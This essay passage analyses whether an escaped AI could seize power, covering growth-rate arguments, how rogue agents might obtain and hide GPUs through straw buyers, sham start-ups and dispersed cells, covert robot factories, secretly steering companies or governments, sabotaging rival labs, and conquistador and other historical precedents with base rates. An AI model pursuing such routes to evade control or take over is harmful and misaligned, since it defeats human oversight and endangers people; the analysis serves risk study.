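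In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued from economics that progress usually comes from a very large number of small improvements, which spread through trade, copying and people changing jobs. One of his precedents is the Industrial Revolution. It began in Britain and made the country rich, but other countries bought British goods and copied British machines. Economists estimate that Britain produced only about 9 percent of the world's output in 1870, after a century of leading the world in industry.

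Keeping discoveries secret gives a small project only a slight advantage. Suppose a project does one percent of the world's research, hides all its results and uses everything that others publish. It has access to 100 improvements for every 99 that its rivals can use. If growth is proportional to improvements, its growth rate is about one percent higher than theirs. In a world that grows 2.6-fold a year, the project would need about 70 years to double its share. To do much better, its researchers would have to be far more productive than everyone else's.

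Yudkowsky replied that an AI could be exactly that. No company or country has been able to redesign its researchers' minds, so its discoveries made it richer but did not make its researchers much cleverer. An AI that improved itself would find its next improvement faster, and would have no reason to share its improvements. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could trade parts of their minds as companies trade goods, so the gains would stay with the AI that made them.

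If growth is fast enough, a small head start becomes decisive. When two projects are on the same path and one is a time $t$ ahead, its ability is greater by a factor of

$$2^{t/d},$$

where $d$ is the time in which ability doubles. With a doubling time of one year, a lead of eight weeks is worth about 11 percent. With a doubling time of one week, the same lead makes the first project 256 times as capable. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about how short $d$ becomes before others catch up, and whether the last few insights arrive in small pieces or in one large one.

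So far, abilities have spread quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of overall capability in November 2026, beating the 169 held by a rival company's model. In a test they also describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security repairs that had not yet reached users. Until recently, building such attacks took special access to a leading model or a lot of expert time, but now anyone can download a model that can do it. This fits Hanson's picture, although Yudkowsky's prediction concerns an AI that can redesign itself without people, which does not exist yet.

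His argument also applies more strongly to the large companies than to an escaped AI, because they have far more hardware for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between research and serving customers, which would leave some 870,000 H100-equivalents for research by December, more than 400 times Sable's 2,000. If self-improvement can make growth very uneven, an AI inside such a company is the most likely to benefit. An escaped AI would have to find a method that needs little computing and that companies with hundreds of thousands of GPUs have not already found.

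### How many GPUs independent agents could hold

Participants in an online discussion considered whether AI agents outside anyone's control could hold on to some of the world's GPUs without ever dominating the world. One argued that agents of roughly human ability would be hard to get rid of, even if the whole world tried, because large numbers of GPUs are in private hands and nobody tracks them. An agent could pay people to buy gaming GPUs in shops, have others collect orders from online sellers, or recruit founders for sham AI start-ups. If no hosting company would take the machines, it could set them up in ordinary office buildings, because a single server does not draw enough power to stand out. Dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security methods, might survive as insurgents and hacker networks do.

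Another participant replied that the more work such agents did, the easier they would be to detect. This participant thought it would be hard to stop them from earning money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computers. A third disagreed, because an effective ban would have to cover everyone who buys or rents a server with eight GPUs. One person in the discussion had rented three such servers the week before without any identity check.

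They also estimated how well a ten-trillion-parameter model would run if it were split across 20 eight-GPU servers that exchange one gigabyte a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre. The connections would limit the GPUs to about 20 to 25 percent of their top speed, and slower or less reliable connections would slow them further. An AI that hid its GPUs in separate places would therefore get less work out of each one than a company that kept them together.

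The participant who thought the agents would be hard to remove did not claim that they could get 5 percent of all GPUs, or as many as a well-funded company. Five percent of the 2025 stock would be a million H100-equivalents, about what Meta's AI laboratory was using. The participant expected governments to be able to keep the agents away from most of the supply, and the agents' position to worsen as manufacturers became more careful about who received new chips. To threaten a takeover, the agents would need much greater abilities, many more resources, or allies already working inside armed forces.

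If governments agree to slow AI down, the world's stock of GPUs might stop growing, and an AI that doubled its own GPUs every 110 days would then reach one percent of that stock in two years. One participant thought that capable AIs on the loose could make a serious slowdown about 20 percent less likely to work. Another answered that governments able to agree on a big slowdown could also agree to throttle rogue agents. The reply was that complete defence might require measures governments would refuse to take, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled AIs to seize resources before the rogue ones did, even by committing crimes.

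None of them disputed that a slowdown would help the agents relative to everyone else, but they disagreed about whether governments that brought about a slowdown would leave the agents alone.

### Living without people

An AI would need more than GPUs to rule. If it governed through people, they would keep running the power stations and chip factories, much as they do now. An AI that removed people would have to replace their work, and writers disagree about when.

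One answer is that it would need its own industry first. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI, unlike people, needs electricity all the time. People who survived an attack could cut the power, bomb the few data centres it depended on, or use their built-in shutdown switches. If the AI built robots first, though, people would see the factories going up and attack before it had finished. The essay proposes building them inside a country that the AI already controls. Robots would build more robots, and humanoid ones would operate machinery designed for people. Chip factories would be the hardest part. Much of this would have to be underground to stay hidden, so it could not use solar power there. The essay suggests the whole process might take about a year.

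That is very fast for an industry that has to become comparable to the world economy. Suppose the AI starts with 10,000 capable robots and wants a billion. That takes 16.6 doublings, so to finish in a year the robots would have to double their number every 22 days while also building the mines, power stations and factories that each new batch requires. If they doubled every six months, it would take more than eight years.

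The opposing view is that an AI would not need a whole economy at first. After removing people, it could live on what they left behind and take its time. Part of this is easy to believe. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, and Epoch AI notes that a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, so a server with eight H100s would need about 11 kilowatts. Solar panels produce on average perhaps a fifth of their rated power, so the server would need about 140 ordinary panels, as many as fit on a large barn, and batteries for the night. The panels would last for decades.

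The chips would wear out sooner. Epoch says AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial. If a tenth of the surviving GPUs failed every year, about a third of the 2025 stock would still work after ten years and about an eighth after twenty. That eighth would be 2.4 million H100-equivalents, many more than one AI would need to keep running. Chips stored as spares would probably last longer.

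Physical repairs would be a bigger problem for the AI than chips. Factories worldwide had more than 4.5 million industrial robots in 2024, but most are arms bolted to the floor, which cannot go to a failed transformer and replace it. Without people, most power grids would fail within days, and each solar-powered site would have to operate on its own. From the first day, the AI would need at least a few mobile robots that could repair the power supply, the servers and one another. With enough of them, it could salvage parts from abandoned machines around the world, but if it had too few, each breakdown would make later repairs harder.

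The machines that print the most advanced chips have more than 100,000 parts and depend on thousands of suppliers, but an AI that could run on old GPUs could start by making much cruder chips. It would have no competitors, so its only deadline would be when its existing equipment wore out.

So the essay's requirement of an industry on the scale of the world economy seems too strict for an AI that only has to survive after people are gone. But the essay's argument about visibility still applies to whatever the AI needs before then, including the robots. The AI would have to build fewer robots in secret if people had already built many capable ones for their own purposes.

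### Taking over without outgrowing the world

An AI could also wait instead of racing for a larger share, keeping a copy or two running until people had filled the world with robots and cheap computers. A server at $20 an hour costs about $175,000 a year, which is far easier to get than $15 billion. But if an AI waited with 2,000 GPUs while the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, its share would fall from one part in 10,000 to about one in 68,000 after two years. Other AIs would become more capable in the meantime, and some of them would be looking for it. Waiting works best if the AI can seize what it is waiting for by surprise, for example through a single flaw in millions of robots, and if no stronger AI finds the flaw first.

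Instead of building up its own power, the AI could attach itself to someone who is already powerful. The essay on robotic infrastructure describes it secretly advising a politician who wins an election, forming part of an electronic government system, or organising a coup. Once it controlled a state, it would have the state's weapons and factories. The essay also explains why this would be hard to repeat everywhere. Different political systems might call for different methods, such as a secret adviser in a dictatorship or a puppet candidate in a democracy, and the AI would have trouble timing these takeovers to coincide. While it consolidated its hold on one country, other AIs could take over others.

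A company might be a better host than a state. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, two leading AI companies start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. An AI that secretly controlled both companies could get most of the world's computing power without growing faster than OpenAI already has. Epoch doubts that such growth can continue for long. Once the companies had bought most of the supply, they could grow only as fast as factories increased production, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The AI would also be under its host's supervision throughout, and it would not have started with nothing.

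Damaging rivals raises an AI's share of the world's computing power by shrinking the total, but the gain is small unless the damage is nearly complete. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If an AI with 2,000 GPUs somehow disabled all of theirs, its own share would rise from 0.01 percent to about 0.03 percent. To reach one percent without growing, it would have to destroy 99 percent of everyone else's computing power. Stopping the chip factories would help even less at first, because the existing chips would remain. An AI aiming for one percent in a year would still have to double its computing power every 55 days instead of every 46.

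Sabotage makes more sense against particular opponents, such as a laboratory about to finish a stronger AI or a team that is close to finding the intruder. Sable uses it this way against rival companies, and the essay's AI hacks foreign projects to slow them down and keep its own factories secret. The victims would have to mistake the damage for accidents or blame somebody else. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States. One government could therefore order a search of most of the world's large data centres, including any the AI was renting.

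## People who rose from obscurity to great power

An AI that could not outgrow the rest of the world might still defeat it, if small forces can beat much larger ones. Daniel Kokotajlo argues from history that they can in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a February 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts. His examples are the Spaniards Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. In the early sixteenth century, each fought opponents who vastly outnumbered him, thousands of miles from home.

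### Three campaigns

Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on the way, allied with others, entered the capital and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. The governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, surprised the new army on the coast and added its survivors to his own. The people of Tenochtitlan then drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. In May 1521 Cortés came back with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders with 400 boats. The city surrendered in August.

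Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one and had just been through a civil war. Its emperor, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, whose men killed the emperor's attendants and took him prisoner. The Spaniards gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and ruled through a puppet emperor, who later rebelled. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

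Afonso usually commanded about 1,000 men, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did. He planned to control Indian Ocean trade by holding a few strategic ports. Kokotajlo dates the plan to 1506 and its completion to 1513. The completion date is generous, because Afonso's attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. But he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and Portugal kept Goa until 1961.

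Kokotajlo thinks these men had better technology than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better. Steel armour did not make a soldier invulnerable, and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He concludes that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mostly because they had more practice. The Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for about a century. Pizarro had talked to Cortés about his conquest, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat.

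Cortés had 500 men against perhaps five million people, so he was outnumbered 10,000 to one. Kokotajlo argues that if a modest edge could overcome such odds, an AI might need only somewhat better planning, persuasion and military software, rather than more strength than everybody else combined. It could also fight through people, advising one human faction against the others until that faction depended on it. The conquistadors fought and betrayed one another throughout their conquests, so AIs would not have to be united either. In a later comment, he contrasted his view with a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk. Carlsmith gave takeover only a 40 percent chance even if AIs seeking power had already escaped and done a trillion dollars of damage.

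Kokotajlo considers the objection that three cases are easy to cherry-pick. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a similar story from the same period, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. This is some evidence for a pattern, since three such conquerors from one corner of Europe in thirty years are unlikely to be a coincidence. But he was searching for a successful conqueror, so he would not have found commanders who sailed in the same years and achieved nothing.

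### Disease, allies and reinforcements

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay on unfalsifiable stories of doom, thought Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, which was disease. Europeans had much more resistance than Native Americans to smallpox and the other diseases they brought. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war. Barnett cited one estimate that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population. He added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, because Africans already had immunity to Europe's diseases and malaria killed the Europeans.

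Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had won without an epidemic, and that even if disease had cut the Americans' strength by 90 percent, it would only have reduced the odds from 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine people in ten loses more than 90 percent of its fighting strength, because too few people are left to give orders or carry them out.

The dates in Mexico give some support to both of them. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, almost a year after Cortés first entered the city, so he got in without its help. But the Aztecs had driven him out by then, and he won only after the epidemic, which probably killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, along with many of Cortés's own allies. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests may need times of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He put Cortés's chance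 of winning without the epidemic at over 10 percent, and possibly over 50. A chance of just over 10 percent would mean that a small force could win, but not that it probably would.

Most of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlan were not Spanish. The historian Matthew Restall puts the Spaniards at less than 1 percent of the attackers (*The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, Oxford University Press, 2021), and Reséndez puts them at one or two percent at most (*500 years after Aztec rule, Mexico confronts a complicated anniversary*, 2021). The largest group was Nahuas, who shared a language with the Aztecs, and many of them had been the empire's subjects. In late June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and executed them on top of the main temple. The Spaniards' allies were able to leave, and tens of thousands of the attackers went home. They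 came back in July, when the defenders were retreating.

So an account in which 500 men beat five million gets the two sides wrong. Dyck (2024) reports in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* that historians now consider it misleading even to ask how a few Spaniards defeated vast empires. They ask instead what led many different groups, each with its own reasons, to fight on the same side. The nineteenth-century writer William Prescott told the story as one of brave and resourceful Europeans. His was one of the long histories that Kokotajlo read to check his essay, but it supports the essay less than it seems to. The histories that Dyck reviews also give Andean and African soldiers a larger part in the conquest of Peru, and describe Incas who captured horses and made Spanish prisoners manufacture gunpowder.

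Restall goes further in his 2018 book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. In Cañizares-Esguerra's summary, Restall argues that Cortés was a mediocrity before and after the war and did not control events during it. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, chose his route to the capital and planned a massacre on the way to punish a city that had deserted them. Moctezuma let the 250 surviving Spaniards in as curiosities and housed them near his zoo. On this account, Cortés largely made up the hostage-taking that Kokotajlo describes, for his king's benefit. Cañizares-Esguerra accepts much of this but objects that Restall treats the Spaniards as the only cruel people in the war, when local lords led massacres too.

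If Restall is right, the Tlaxcalans used Cortés at least as much as he used them, and the closest AI parallel would be a faction that uses an AI to defeat its rivals, with the AI having little say. But Spain still ended up ruling Mexico for three centuries, although by Restall's account this happened slowly. In August 1521 two Indigenous cities were better placed to dominate the region than the thousand Spaniards there, and campaigns in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years.

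Spain could wait because it kept sending people. About 1,800 Spaniards died in the war, more than three times as many as had landed with Cortés. New ships also brought men, horses and ammunition during the siege. Kokotajlo correctly answers that Spain never committed more than a tiny part of its strength, but an expedition that can replace all its losses is much safer than one that can't. Cortés could also tell people that he spoke for a distant king, even while he was disobeying that king's governor. A lone AI would have to make its own replacements, though it could falsely claim similar authority.

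Restall and the historian Ross Hassig agree with Kokotajlo that Spanish weapons did not give an overwhelming advantage. One of the essay's readers quoted a military historian who strongly disagrees and thinks that American armies were thousands of years behind Old World ones in military technology, and that a Roman legion could have won if it had crossed the Atlantic. If so, Cortés would show what an enormous technological lead can do, which nobody disputes.

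Afonso had a larger lead at sea than on land. The same military historian thought no ship in the Indian Ocean could beat Portuguese warships. Barnett objected that Afonso took ports, not countries, and Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a city-state with many more people and soldiers than Afonso had. That is a fair reply about one city, but Afonso could hold a port because ships could supply it, so an inland army could not easily starve it out. Holding ports did not give him power over most of the people who lived around the Indian Ocean.

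Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, partly answers these criticisms by describing conquest as diplomacy. The conqueror persuades people to obey by winning battles and by looking like the ruler everyone else is about to accept. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than all the opponents at once. In the discussion afterwards, he noted that 98 percent of Cortés's army was native, which supports this account. He also said that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth, and that the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times.

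This model is better than the one he was attacking, and it fits most of what the historians say. It also makes the first step more important, because a conqueror has to look like a plausible winner before anyone joins. Cortés looked like one because he had horses, cannons and 500 armed men.

### What each of them started with

Before he met any allies, Cortés had about eleven ships, about fifteen years' experience in Spain's Caribbean colonies and a commission from the governor of Cuba, who cancelled it too late to stop him. Pizarro had already made two unsuccessful voyages down the coast, and had a royal licence that named him governor of the land he was about to invade. Afonso was a king's officer with a fleet. None of them started with close to nothing. Three other people started with less, although each found something large that others had already built.

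| Person | Starting assets | What was ready to use | Time to reach the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | Ships, about 500 soldiers, a commission | Enemies of the Aztecs; later an epidemic | Two years to take the capital |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers, a royal licence | An empire just out of a civil war | Months to seize the emperor, 40 years to end resistance |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | A royal fleet, about 1,000 soldiers | Rival rulers and rich trading ports | About nine years |
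| Napoleon Bonaparte | A scholarship and a junior officer's post | A huge army short of officers | 14 years |
| Vladimir Lenin | A small party and a following in exile | A collapsing state and a mutinous garrison | Seven months after his return |
| Satoshi Nakamoto | Skill, a computer and a false name | The internet and free cryptographic methods | Some years, for a fortune without power |

Napoleon came from a family of minor nobles in Corsica, and the French king paid for his schooling. In 1785 he graduated from the military academy in Paris 42nd in a class of 58 and became a second lieutenant at 16. The French Revolution did the most to change his prospects. Thousands of noble officers fled abroad, leaving their posts open, while the government raised an army of about 750,000 men. Napoleon was a captain in the summer of 1793 and a general by the end of the year, after his artillery helped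 recapture the port of Toulon.

Napoleon took power in November 1799 with the help of Emmanuel Sieyès, one of the five directors who governed France. Sieyès wanted to overthrow his own government and needed a popular general to do it. His first choice, Barthélemy Joubert, had died in battle that August. When the plan went wrong in the parliament, Napoleon's soldiers cleared the chamber. Napoleon was extremely able, but the army, the political crisis and even the plot already existed when he joined.

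Lenin had spent most of the years since 1900 in exile, living on party funds, his writing and help from his family. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution. The Tsar fell two months later. Germany, which wanted Russia out of the First World War, let Lenin and about thirty companions cross its territory by train. His party, the Bolsheviks, had perhaps 24,000 members at the start of 1917 and claimed around 200,000 by late summer. Soldiers in the capital, Petrograd, did not want to go to the front and would not defend the government that had replaced the Tsar.

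For part of that year Lenin was in roughly the position of an AI that can only send messages. The government wanted to arrest him, so he hid, mostly in Finland, and wrote letters urging the party's leaders to seize power at once. They voted to keep only one copy of the letters and did nothing. They agreed to an uprising in October, after he returned in disguise to argue with them in person. An AI could join such a meeting by video, and might be more persuasive than Lenin. But Lenin's letters failed even though he already led the people he was writing to.

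Bitcoin's creator or creators used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, and nobody has proved who was behind it. Nakamoto sent a paper to a cryptography mailing list in October 2008, and in January 2009 released software that let anyone join the Bitcoin network and earn new coins. Researchers estimate that Nakamoto earned about 1.1 million coins, and almost none have moved since. In October 2025, when a coin reached about $126,000, they were worth nearly $140 billion.

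This is the closest of the six to a minimal-asset start, since Nakamoto needed no bank, company or passport and never had to appear in person. But the fortune came too slowly to pay for anything at the beginning. In May 2010 somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas worth about $41. At that price even 1.1 million coins would have been worth about $4,500, enough to rent a $20-an-hour server for nine days. Strangers then gave the coins their value by buying them, running the network and improving its software for free. Nakamoto could stay anonymous partly because the coins were not moved. Selling a large share would have lowered the price and led people to search for the seller. Left unspent, the coins gave Nakamoto no command over soldiers, even when they were worth a hundred billion dollars.

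### A rough base rate

Histories of people like these can serve as a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to judge how likely a new one is. The class is useful only if it includes the failures, very few of which people remember. Its cases must also have started out like the new one, because the odds change enormously with the starting point.

Conquistadors are the easiest group to count. Asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Adding Cortés and Pizarro gives two successes in 8 to 14 expeditions, or 14 to 25 percent. Many failed because there was no third great empire to find, and Cortés and Pizarro nearly failed too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor had sent to arrest Cortés, later took about 300 men into Florida, and four of them survived. The success rate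 is still high for such an ambitious undertaking, but everyone counted already had ships and soldiers.

Plotters who already have some military or political power do better still. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, almost exactly half, succeeded. People tend to attempt a coup when they expect to win, so the rate would be lower for a plotter chosen at random.

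For somebody who starts with almost nothing, the calculation has to begin much earlier. Roughly seven billion people reached adulthood between 1789 and 1989. Suppose that one in a thousand made a serious attempt to gain great power, whether through politics, revolution or the army. Suppose too that 50 people rose from outside the ruling class to lead a great power in that time, which is a generous count that has room for elected leaders such as Abraham Lincoln. The chance of success per attempt is then

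$$\frac{50}{7 \times 10^{9} \times 0.001} \approx \frac{1}{140{,}000}.$$

Nobody knows how many people tried, so the table shows how much the answer depends on that guess.

| Share of adults who tried | Number who tried | Chance of leading a great power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 million | 1 in 140,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 700,000 | 1 in 14,000 |

Nobody has ever ruled the world, and even the leaders of great powers have fallen far short of it. Napoleon's empire at its largest had about 44 million people, roughly 4 percent of humanity, and the state that Lenin founded had about 7 percent. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, we can be about 95 percent confident that each had less than a $3/n$ chance of success. For seven million attempts, that upper limit is about one in 2.3 million.

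These figures describe the chance that a particular person succeeds, which is different from the chance that somebody does. France had about 10,000 army officers in 1789, and one of them became emperor. Any particular officer had a tiny chance, but once the government was failing and Sieyès was looking for a general, some general was quite likely to take over. Similarly, a crisis might give one of many escaped AIs an opening even if each of them was very unlikely to succeed.

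### Why the rate may not fit an AI

Ambitious people usually get only a handful of attempts at power, but an AI can copy itself and have each copy try. If each copy had an independent 1 in 140,000 chance, about 97,000 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and a thousand would give less than one percent. These odds are too high because, as with repeated thefts, real attempts would not be independent. Copies could also cooperate as one organisation of thousands whose members never sleep or compete for the leadership, an advantage nobody in the reference class had.

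The historical rate also applies only to people, whose abilities vary within a narrow range. If an AI were much better at strategy than any human, the record of human attempts would be a poor guide to its chances. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could probably take over with a smaller advantage, if it were as far above our best people as they are above average ones, because the conquistadors were surely closer than that in ability to the people they defeated. But that comparison leaves out the ships, diseases and allies that also helped the conquistadors win.

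The rate also overstates an AI's chances for other reasons. Nobody was hunting Napoleon when he was a lieutenant, and the cryptographers who read Nakamoto's paper saw no reason to stop Bitcoin. People often tolerate an ambitious person until it is too late because such people are common and nearly all of them fail. They would treat an AI that had escaped from a large company as an emergency as soon as they noticed it, while it was still weak.

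An AI also has no citizenship, so it cannot stand for election, hold a commission or inherit an office, which were the usual routes to power for the people in the class. It could work through a human who can, as the AI adviser in Kokotajlo's argument does. But the human would then hold the office, and the AI would keep its power only if the human kept taking its advice.

Loyalty is probably the hardest asset for an AI to replace. In late February 1815 Napoleon escaped from exile on the island of Elba with about 1,000 men, landing in France on 1 March. The king sent troops to stop him, and near Grenoble he walked up to them and dared them to shoot their emperor. They joined him instead, and he reached Paris less than three weeks after landing, with almost no fighting. Those soldiers knew his face, and many had served under him. Some people already feel strongly attached to chatbots, so an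 AI might eventually inspire such loyalty too. But it would have to win over people with weapons, who could instead rally their neighbours against it by pointing out that it wasn't human, an appeal nobody could have made against Napoleon.
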